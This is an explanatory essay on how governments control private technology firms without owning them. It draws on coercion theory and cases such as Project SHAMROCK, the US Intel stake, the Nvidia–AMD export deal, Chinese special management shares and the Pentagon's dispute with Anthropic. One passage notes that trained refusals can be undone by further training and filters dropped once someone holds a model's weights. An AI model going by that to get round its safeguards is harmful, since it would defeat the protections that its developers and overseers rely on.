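# How governments control private technology firms without owning them

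## What it means to control a firm without owning it

Control without ownership is a state's power to decide what a private firm does on some matter without holding a controlling share in it. The firm keeps its shareholders, directors and profits, but the state makes the final decision on specific questions, such as whether a network carries a wiretap or which countries may buy a chip. Governments have exercised this power over telegraph companies, telephone networks, makers of cipher machines, internet platforms and, in the 2020s, developers of artificial intelligence.

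The shareholders who own a company hold title to it, receive a share of any profits the directors pay out, and elect those directors, usually with one vote per share. A shareholder who can reliably decide that election has a controlling share. More than half of the votes is normally enough, and a third may be enough if thousands of small investors hold the rest and few of them vote. Control over a given matter, by contrast, belongs to whoever decides it, even if they own no shares. For example, a family may own every share of a drug company, but the company still needs a regulator's approval before it can sell any drugs.

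How would an observer know that the state, and not the firm, had decided? Max Weber's definition of power helps here. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, a study of how states and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other, quote it: the probability that one party to a relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. The resistance matters. A ministry that asks a firm to do what the firm had already planned has settled nothing, so the thing to look for is a firm that wanted something else and then did what the state asked. (Singh and Reuel go on to adopt a wider notion, which covers any ability to influence, constrain or enable the other side. On that notion a research grant counts as power, and so does nearly everything else a government does.)

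The American company Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. In November 2026, its board rejected an offer by its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to return after a scandal, then reinstated him days later. Between the two decisions, President Donald Trump called for the reinstatement, and administration officials spent a weekend planning for it and offering the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). Trump had an incentive to claim credit, and the board's chairman said that Huang's return served the stockholders, but the board had rejected that return only days earlier. Choosing the chief executive is about the most important thing a board does. Both accounts describe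 influence through presidential pressure and official assurances, and neither mentions shareholder votes.

Control also has degrees. A state may only have the right to know what a firm is doing, or it may be able to forbid an action or tell the firm which action to take. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Washington's growing control over AI developers in similar stages and, like other forecasts, calls this escalation soft nationalization. The stages before outright seizure of the company are visibility (reports and tests), conditional permission, and operational integration, in which the government directs some of a firm's capacity and has classified work done inside it.

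And control goes by subject. States have sought it over at least five:

- Data, meaning the records and messages that a firm holds about its users.
- Product design, for instance whether a phone network has a lawful-access capability, a function built in so that authorities can obtain its data.
- Permitted uses. A government may forbid customers to use a product in some way, or it may insist on a use that the firm itself forbids.
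- Access, or who may have the product at all. Export controls, which restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, belong here.
- Release: whether a new product comes out, and when.

A telephone company may have no choice about handing over call records but be completely free to set its prices. So asking whether the government controls a firm is usually unhelpful without specifying which of the firm's decisions.

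### Three routes to the same records

A state can control a firm it does not own through co-optation, law or intrusion. In co-optation, the state uses contracts, favours, shared staff or informal pressure to get the firm to serve its aims, without a binding order. In control by law, the state uses statutes and orders that the firm must obey. This is usually called compelled assistance when the firm is required to help the authorities. In intrusion, the state enters the firm's systems without its consent.

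Heron, an invented firm, runs a messaging service with 30 million users. It encrypts their messages and cannot read them. But its servers need each message's destination to deliver it, so Heron keeps 90 days of traffic records showing which account wrote to which, when, and from what network address. The interior ministry wants those records.

Suppose first that the ministry pays. It signs a contract for "network analysis" at 4 million a year, and a Heron engineer sets up a nightly copy. The chief executive and a handful of staff know about it. Heron has consented and can stop when the contract ends, but its users have not consented. The payment might appear in published accounts or procurement records, unless the ministry classifies it. Otherwise, the public would learn of it only through a leak. Heron has no reason to sue. A user may well have a claim under privacy law, but would first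 have to find out about the copying. Now suppose that, before the signing, an official mentions that another ministry is still reviewing Heron's merger. The contract is the same, but Heron's consent counts for much less. Informal pressure of this kind, backed by an open or implied threat, is called jawboning.

The ministry could instead serve an order under a surveillance statute. Heron's lawyers can see what the firm must hand over and which section of the statute requires it. The order does not need Heron's consent, but Heron can argue in court that it exceeds the law. Heron may be the only party able to do so, because such orders often forbid the firm to tell its users. The public can read the statute and perhaps a yearly count of orders.

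The ministry's hackers might instead steal an administrator's password and copy the records off Heron's server. Heron does not know about the theft, so it cannot agree, refuse or sue. If its security team finds traces a year later, Heron still has to prove who sent the hackers. If a foreign state sent them, that state's immunity in national courts will often block a lawsuit.

| | Payment | Order | Break-in |
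|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm knows | Everything, though perhaps only a few executives do | What it must hand over, and under which law | Nothing, until it detects the entry |
| Does it consent? | Yes, though perhaps under pressure | Consent is irrelevant | No |
| What the public can learn | Little without a leak or a published contract | The statute, sometimes yearly totals | Nothing until someone discovers and discloses it |
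| Who can sue | Users, if they find out | The firm; users, if they find out | The firm and users, after discovery, if they can identify the intruder |

The routes also differ in what they let a government do. Hackers can copy Heron's records and might even alter its software unnoticed, but they cannot make its management rewrite the terms of service or postpone a product. An order can, as far as a statute allows. Money can buy anything that management is willing to sell, for as long as that management stays. Many governments also combine routes by paying firms the costs of complying with an order.

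### Cases at the edge

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, looked to its customers like an ordinary private firm throughout its history. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it and had its machines designed so that their codebreakers could read the customers' messages. The BND left in the early 1990s and the CIA in 2018, and the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF exposed the arrangement in 2020. Crypto AG after 1970 falls outside the definition because the two agencies owned it outright, but the years before the purchase fall within it. From the early 1950s its founder, Boris Hagelin, had an understanding with American codebreakers that the best machines would go only to countries Washington approved, and he later took payments for it. This was co-optation, and it was vulnerable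 because it depended on Hagelin himself. By 1970 he was in his late seventies, and an informal understanding would not have bound his successor.

The US government's stake in Intel, the American chipmaker, is nearly the opposite of Chinese special management shares, which combine a tiny holding with a real say. The US government holds its shares openly, but they carry very little say. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would take 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion and 9.9 percent of the company. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Trump wrote that the United States "fully owns and controls 10%" of Intel, as Price and Liedtke (2025) reported. The government does own the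 shares, but they give it little control over the company. If anything, the deal strengthened the directors, who can now count on a large block of friendly votes. Intel warned in a filing that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders", according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

One term of the deal does bear on a specific decision, whether Intel sells its foundry business, which manufactures chips. For five years the government may buy a further 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in the foundry falls below 51 percent. Figures in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) put the value of the government's shares in early November 2026 at about $24 billion, or roughly $55 each. At that price, a sale of the foundry would let the government buy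 some 220 million shares at $35 below their value, a loss of nearly $8 billion for other shareholders. Intel remains free to sell, but doing so would be expensive, and more so the higher its share price.

The stronger evidence of control comes from how the government got the shares. Early in August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, later warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", according to Intel's internal notes. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes these notes, which surfaced in a shareholder lawsuit. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors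 approved the deal two days later. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, who sued in the federal court in Delaware in April 2026 (Justia, *Paisner v. Tan et al*, 2026), alleges that they "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. The minutes show the reluctance that Weber's test requires, though a board can dislike an offer and still judge that the immediate cash is worth taking. If Paisner is right, the government already had control over Intel and used it to obtain the shares.

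Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a government stake far larger than 10 percent. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which he introduced on 18 June, would tax AI companies in stock, requiring each to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the company. It covers firms with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or large models. A firm with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so existing investors would keep their shares but own half as much of the firm. The new shares would match the old ones class by class, so the government would hold half the votes even if a founder had special voting stock. A seven-member commission would cast those votes and appoint as many directors to each board as the stake allows. Under the U.S. Senate text, those directors could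 put worker welfare or public safety above the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for it.

This is plainly ownership, and in most companies exactly half of the votes would give control, because the other shareholders would seldom all vote together. The bill is a useful boundary case because Sanders wants the shares largely for control. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a commission that would use its votes to block harmful decisions, and quotes the senator saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. Yet the bill bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. On a plain reading, the commission could not use those votes to slow all the leading developers together. Congress would still need to pass an ordinary statute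 to do that, which would not require owning any shares.

Trump has floated a milder idea. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) describes talks about AI firms voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns going to public purposes such as dividends for households. This would give the public a claim on profits but no evident say in how the firms are run. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to any public stake in AI companies. He argues that a government that buys from a firm, taxes it and investigates it cannot stay neutral once it also owns part of it (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

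Some ordinary laws also count as control under this definition. A 20 percent tax on profits does not, because it makes some choices less rewarding but leaves the firm to choose. A tax would be control only if the rate were so steep that the firm had one viable option. A law requiring seat belts in every car is control, because it settles a question of design regardless of what the manufacturer prefers, and the state owns no part of the factory. It seems correct to include such laws, though some readers will find the definition too broad because it also covers fire exit requirements. These laws control a small matter through a published rule that applies to all firms alike and that any of them can contest in court. The hard cases are those in which the state singles out one firm or keeps its demand secret.

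### What there is to control in an AI system

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the program predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The trained weights are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can run the model, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

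Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The Sanders bill, for example, sets the threshold for a large model at 10^25 operations. One chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take under twelve days. Compute is a rough measure of ability because better methods get more out of the same arithmetic, so the bill would have the Treasury adjust the threshold every year.

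Most people use frontier models through hosted access. They send a request over the internet, the model runs in a data centre operated by the developer or a cloud company, and they receive only the answer, never the weights. The host can keep records of requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls and cannot recall the copies.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with things its developer forbids, such as building a weapon. Some are in the model's weights, because the developer has trained it to refuse. Others are outside the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, or checks on who is opening an account. Someone with the weights can undo much of the trained refusal with some further training, and can run the model without the filters. A government with a copy of the weights can therefore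 set its own rules, while one that only has an account must work within the developer's rules or get the developer to change them.

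## How governments co-opt firms

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) introduced the term co-optation to the study of organisations. Selznick, an American sociologist, had studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and produced electricity and fertiliser in the South. Farm organisations in the valley were strong enough to obstruct the Authority, so it ran its farm programmes with them and gave them a say in policy. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or survival. Sometimes the newcomers get visible positions but little power, which makes the organisation look open to the public. In other cases they get real influence that is not publicised. The farm groups got real influence and used it to shift the Authority's programme towards their own interests.

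A government dealing with a private firm wants something the firm has and is rarely worried about its own survival. Selznick's account is still useful because it describes control through inclusion, and inclusion can harm the side that offers it. Daniel C. Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, found that in rural China it harmed the villagers instead. When their local leaders got seats in formal political bodies, the state could more easily requisition land, enforce family planning and head off collective protest. His evidence concerns villages, so it is only suggestive about companies.

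In lobbying, the firm influences the state rather than the reverse. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a critical history from a British think tank, gives the example of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, formed in 2018. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and its members included top executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It advised the president and Congress to finance AI research and leave most of the work to firms and universities. Common Wealth treats this as industry writing its own policy. Selznick might have seen it as the government absorbing an industry it needed. The membership list fits both readings, so choosing between them again depends on knowing which side yielded to the other.

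### Threats, offers and baselines

A firm that gives way to a government may have been induced or coerced. Most philosophical work on this distinction starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* condenses his conditions, which can be restated for a ministry and a firm. The ministry wants to stop the firm from doing something, such as refusing a request. It tells the firm that refusing will bring a consequence that makes refusal less attractive than compliance. The firm believes this and complies, partly to avoid the consequence.

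A threat and an ordinary commercial offer have nearly the same structure. A robber proposes to hurt a passerby unless she hands over her purse, and a travel agent proposes to withhold a holiday unless a customer pays. A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, meaning how things would have stood without the proposal. People who keep their purses normally go unharmed, so the robber is making a threat. People who pay nothing normally get no holiday, so the travel agent would leave the customer no worse off than the baseline and is only making an offer.

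Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but both words can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what anyone owes another human being, and the second answer is surely right. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers.

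Alan Wertheimer relied on the moral baseline throughout *Coercion* (1987), the standard work on the subject. In his view, a proposal is a threat if the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, usually by violating a right. It coerces only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This approach ties coercion to wrongdoing, which makes it awkward to say that the police coerce anyone justifiably.

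The choice of baseline determines whether Heron, the invented messaging firm whose merger was under review when the interior ministry asked for its records, received an offer or a threat. Suppose the merger meets every legal test and is worth 50 million to Heron, and an official hints that it will fail unless Heron signs. If officials in that country always trade approvals for favours, Heron never expected a free approval. Refusing leaves it no worse off than it expected, so the hint counts as an offer under the predictive baseline. But if the state owes every applicant a decision on the merits, refusing costs Heron 50 million, and the hint is a threat. The predictive baseline therefore makes each abuse of discretion look more innocent as such abuse becomes more routine.

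### Thirty years of telegrams

Under Project SHAMROCK, which ran from August 1945 to May 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams. Military intelligence had received such copies during the Second World War as part of censorship, and the Army asked the companies to continue afterwards. The National Security Agency (NSA), the codebreaking agency that President Truman created in 1952, inherited the arrangement. In the early 1960s the companies switched from paper to magnetic tape, and every day an NSA courier took the train to New York and returned with reels holding the previous day's messages. The companies wanted to keep the reels, so in 1966 the NSA got the CIA to rent an office in New York where the NSA could copy them. Snider describes in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* how he pieced the story together as a lawyer for Frank Church's Senate committee,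 which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975.

The companies differed in what they handed over. According to testimony before the Church Committee (1975), RCA Global and ITT World Communications supplied most of their international traffic, and the NSA picked out what it wanted. Western Union International sorted its own traffic and passed on only the messages of certain foreign targets and all those sent to one country.

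Nothing in this evidence suggests a threat. A retired RCA executive told Snider that the Army's request for help had been enough for him. Louis Tordella, the NSA's longtime deputy director, said of the companies that "none of 'em ever got a nickel for what they did". These witnesses had a stake in the matter and were speaking up to thirty years later about conduct that could bring lawsuits. No one could check their memories against a contract, because the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents and Snider's requests to all three turned up no written agreement.

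The companies hesitated at first because their lawyers advised in 1945 that intercepting messages in peacetime would be illegal. The executives wanted the Attorney General's personal assurance of protection before they went ahead, and Tordella believed they had been told that the Attorney General and Truman approved. On Nozick's test this was an offer, whichever baseline one uses. The companies could have refused and carried on their business as before, and those that agreed got protection from a law that the government enforced.

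But the NSA eventually did more than the companies had agreed to. Their executives testified that they had assumed the agency wanted foreign intelligence, and that they knew of no attempt by their companies to get the agency to promise this. Tordella conceded that in a few cases the NSA had used the names of American citizens to select messages, and that it would have sorted the SHAMROCK tapes by those names too. The Church Committee found that by September 1973 the FBI alone had placed more than 600 people and organisations on the NSA's watch lists, many of them protesters against government policy. With no contract and no right to inspect, the companies had no way to notice the change or object to it. Nozick's test misses this because it covers only how a firm came to agree, not what the government did afterwards. It also leaves out the customers, whom nobody had asked about handing over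 their messages.

The committee's staff split over whether to publish the companies' names. Snider wanted to withhold them, arguing that the firms had acted out of patriotism and that exposure would discourage others from helping. The chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. President Ford telephoned senators, and Attorney General Edward Levi appealed to them in person, but the committee voted to publish the names, largely along party lines.

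### A share of the China revenue

The deal that Nvidia and AMD made with Washington in 2025 is harder to classify. In April, the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened to comply with earlier export controls. AMD needed one too for its comparable chip, the MI308. In August, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied in person for permission to resume sales, both companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China. Trump said that he had asked Huang for 20 percent and that Huang had talked him down.

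In December 2025 Trump expanded the terms, announcing that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25 percent share. In January 2026 the administration changed the payment into a 25 percent import tariff on certain advanced chips. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and the new licensing rules required them to be tested in the United States before going to China, so the government could collect the tariff when they entered the country.

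Replacing the revenue share with an import tariff had a legal advantage. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licence applications. A share of revenue in return for a licence looks very much like an export tax or a licence fee, while a tariff on imports is at least a familiar kind of tax.

Whether the original proposal was a threat depends on the baseline, and there are at least three candidates.

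| Baseline | What refusing to pay would mean for Nvidia | Threat or offer? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, before the licence requirement | It loses sales that it was free to make | Threat |
| Early August 2025, with the requirement in force and no licences issued | It stays where it is | Offer |
| What the law provides: a decision on security grounds, free of charge | It loses a fair decision, and perhaps the sales | Threat |

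Defenders of the deal could compare the government to a merchant who raises his prices, but the comparison is weak. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, summarises the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's argument that such a merchant leaves customers worse off than before but has only made them a poorer offer. On this view, the government had been giving licences away and began to charge for them. But the merchant owns his goods and may sell them for any reason, whereas Congress gave the executive branch the power to refuse exports in order to protect national security and foreign policy. Sending 15 percent of the revenue to the Treasury protects neither, because it does not reduce any danger the H20 posed to the country.

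David Zimmerman's view of coercive offers fits the case better. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an employer offers a destitute islander work for very low pay. Zimmerman counts the offer as coercive if the employer has also been preventing anyone from building boats, but not if the islander is simply stranded, because he compares the offer with the situation the islander would have been in without the employer's interference. Washington similarly imposed the licence requirement itself, in April, and was selling relief from it by August.

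Even so, it would be odd to describe Nvidia as a victim, because it wanted the deal, campaigned for it and stood to keep 85% of the revenue. The April requirement may also have been justified on security grounds, in which case the company had no claim to the sales. In the same meetings, Nvidia successfully lobbied the government to change its export policy, and the government co-opted Nvidia by obtaining a payment that no statute entitled it to. Neither company had much reason to challenge the terms in court, and outsiders would have struggled to show that the deal had injured them personally, as American courts require before hearing a case.

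### One percent and a party committee

China has made the arrangement more permanent through special management shares. A state investor takes about 1 percent of an internet company, usually of the subsidiary that holds the important Chinese licences, and gets far greater rights than a stake of that size normally carries. In April 2021, an investment vehicle owned by state bodies, including a fund under the national internet regulator, bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The state investor gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. ByteDance has said that the stake does not affect its operations outside China, including TikTok.

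The state's one director in three can be outvoted. The scheme partly makes up for this by giving the state shareholder a say over content, and in some cases a veto. The shareholder's identity is probably more important. When a director represents the body that issues and revokes the company's licences, the other two have good reason to listen. The US government's stake in Intel is much larger, but it is passive and lacks this feature.

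The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for its activities. By official figures, about 73 percent of private companies had one by the end of 2017. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In private companies its role varies, and in many it does little beyond study sessions and welfare work. Its members are mostly the firm's own employees, often including senior managers, so the same people serve both the company and the party.

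In 2018, Chinese regulators ordered ByteDance to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen the Communist Party's work inside the company and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The order covered only the app, but Zhang volunteered these changes while regulators still had power over the company's other products.

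Nozick's test gives odd results here. Chinese internet firms expect their licences to depend on official goodwill, so if the baseline is what firms expect to happen, the sale of a 1 percent stake counts as an offer of better relations. A baseline of legal rights does not help much either, because a regulator with very wide discretion owes applicants very little. The deal counts as a threat only if we assume that governments owe firms published criteria and an impartial decision, whatever local law provides. That assumption is reasonable, but it is a claim about legitimate government that the facts of the deal cannot establish.

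### Persuasion and coercion in American courts

American judges have drawn the line between persuasion and coercion mainly in cases about speech. Under the First Amendment, officials may argue, criticise and urge, but they may not suppress speech themselves or coerce a bookseller or an insurer into doing it for them.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent a wholesaler lists of books it considered unfit for young people. In its notices, the commission thanked him in advance for his cooperation and told him that it recommended prosecutions and that the local police had copies of the lists. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done in response. The wholesaler stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. The commission argued that it could not punish anyone and that the wholesaler was free to ignore it. The Supreme Court considered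 the substance of the notices rather than their form and ruled for the publishers, since people do not lightly disregard an official's veiled threat of prosecution.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned an alleged offer of leniency. Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which had found that insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights group, broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, it did not matter whether this was called a threat or an inducement, because Vullo was using her power over Lloyd's to punish the NRA's advocacy. The justices found four factors used by lower courts helpful but not exhaustive: the official's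 wording and tone, her authority over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

The NRA won on the principle but did not get damages. In July 2025 the appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from personal liability because earlier cases had not clearly established that conduct like hers was unlawful.

The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed at an earlier stage. Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They produced many emails from officials, some of them angry. But the platforms had begun to restrict such posts before much of the pressure, and they often rejected officials' requests. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction because they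 had not linked particular removals to particular officials or shown that they were likely to be harmed in the same way again. The majority did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one user had shown enough, and that officials would learn from the ruling to apply pressure subtly.

Alito's worry seems justified. A firm's executives are best placed to prove a threat, but they have to keep dealing with the official who made it. The Commerce Department's warning to Intel became public only because a shareholder sued. A user whose post is removed usually sees only the platform's decision. A firm also nearly always has its own reasons for doing what the government wanted, such as public opinion, advertisers or the law.

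These precedents also cover less than the word jawboning suggests, because they protect only speech. A telegraph company that hands over messages, or a chipmaker that hands over revenue, would need another legal basis to challenge the government's pressure.

### Buying as a way of governing

Governments can also persuade firms by declining to buy from them. A 2026 executive order set up a framework under which developers may let the government examine powerful new models before wider release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing. Jessica Tillipman (2026) argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal purchasing can still make the framework binding. The leading developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. They had also recently seen the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic lead to a government-wide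 ban on the company's products, which a court later temporarily blocked.

Tillipman describes several ways this could happen. Congress could write the requirement into purchasing law, as it did when it told agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Many vendors then built accessibility into all their products, because a separate federal version would have cost more. The president could act without Congress, through budget-office memos and changes to procurement rules. Or a single agency could put the framework into its own tender without any general rule.

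A tender can make participation in the review a floor, which a developer must meet to win, or a discriminator, which only adds to a bidder's score. Suppose two bidders earn 84 and 82 points out of 100 for quality, and the agency adds 5 points for participation. If only the weaker bidder has taken part, it wins by 87 to 84. Its rival will probably take part next time, though nobody has required it to. Tillipman thinks that the discriminator is often more powerful at first for this reason, and that agencies tend to turn it into a floor later.

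The requirement can also reach firms that never sell to the government. A contractor that builds a federal service on another developer's model has to certify that it meets the contract's terms, and a false certification can expose it to heavy liability. So it writes the same terms into its agreement with that developer. The Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI explicitly binds subcontractors at every tier.

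Tillipman's main precedents are FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, and the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for defence contractors. FedRAMP began as budget-office guidance, became a practical necessity for selling cloud services to agencies, and ended up in a statute. The Pentagon's scheme grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract requirement, though she notes that contractors delayed it for years and got it narrowed. These cases show that voluntary schemes can become mandatory, but not how often they do, since anyone looking for precedents will remember the ones that did. The Energy Department clause is better evidence, because an agency turned a White House policy on AI into a condition of payment within about a year.

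One reply is that any buyer may set its terms. A hospital can require security tests before it installs software, and people don't usually call that regulation. The Supreme Court took this view in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), in which steel companies objected to minimum wages for work on federal contracts. It held that the government, like a private person, could choose its suppliers and set the conditions on which it would deal. Nozick's test seems to support the same conclusion. No developer has a right to a federal contract, so one that refuses the review and loses the sale is no worse off than the baseline.

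Tillipman answers that the government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and controls access to federal business, and that no ordinary customer does all three. Size alone does not seem enough to defeat the reply. An agency that will run a model on its own networks has good reason to want it tested, however large its budget. The reply is weaker when a condition has less to do with what the government is buying. A developer does end up worse off than a firm that never bid if it must change what it sells to everyone else, or if refusing brings penalties beyond the lost contract. American law sets a similar limit for speech. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its grants paid for, but could not make American grantees adopt its opinions as their own.

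The review framework differs from ordinary purchasing even more in its secrecy. A software company can read the hospital's conditions and decide whether the sale is worth the trouble. Under the 2026 order, the director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models need special handling, and developers have no right to see the assessment. A losing bidder can challenge the published terms of a tender, but probably not the benchmark behind them. Tillipman would publish the method but keep the test questions and threat details secret. The Commerce Department's civilian AI testing office would be in charge of the standard, and accredited outside assessors would do some of the testing.

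## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, began supplying the US military with AI in 2024 on terms that prohibited two uses. Over the winter of 2025–26, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the government then went far beyond switching to other suppliers.

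Anthropic's military usage policy restricted the use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In lethal autonomous warfare, a model would select a target, determine that it met the conditions for attack and launch the strike without a human decision. The policy was otherwise fairly permissive and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

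Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons on its own, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be legal and still do harm. The Department had more reason to object to the second argument, because it was a contractor's judgement about public policy rather than a supplier's warning about its own product.

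### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy by directing that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

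Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that the government may exclude because its product endangers government systems, and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits.

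Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that depended on it, such as the Department, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation, which the government had never applied to an American company, and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin's first decision in the case, gives examples of what these measures meant. The National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor.

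Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation two days earlier, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while the appeals court in Washington dates it to 6 March, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. By the end of September the Department said it had stopped using them.

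### The threat Hegseth did not carry out

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep industry supplying the Korean War. Section 101 lets the president require a firm to accept orders he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. If a factory has promised an airline 1,000 engines and the Air Force places a priority order for 300, the factory must build the 300 first. Another section protects the factory from damages if the airline sues over the delay.

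Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them and on what conditions. Section 705 lets him demand reports and records from firms. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority or allocation order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Most of the Act's powers are temporary. When Hegseth made his threat, they were due to expire after 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them again.

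President Joe Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but only to collect information. His executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. Critics objected that Biden was using a law about defence supplies to regulate an industry. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished its rule on regular reporting. Hegseth, by contrast, wanted to use the Act to change the terms of sale and possibly the model itself.

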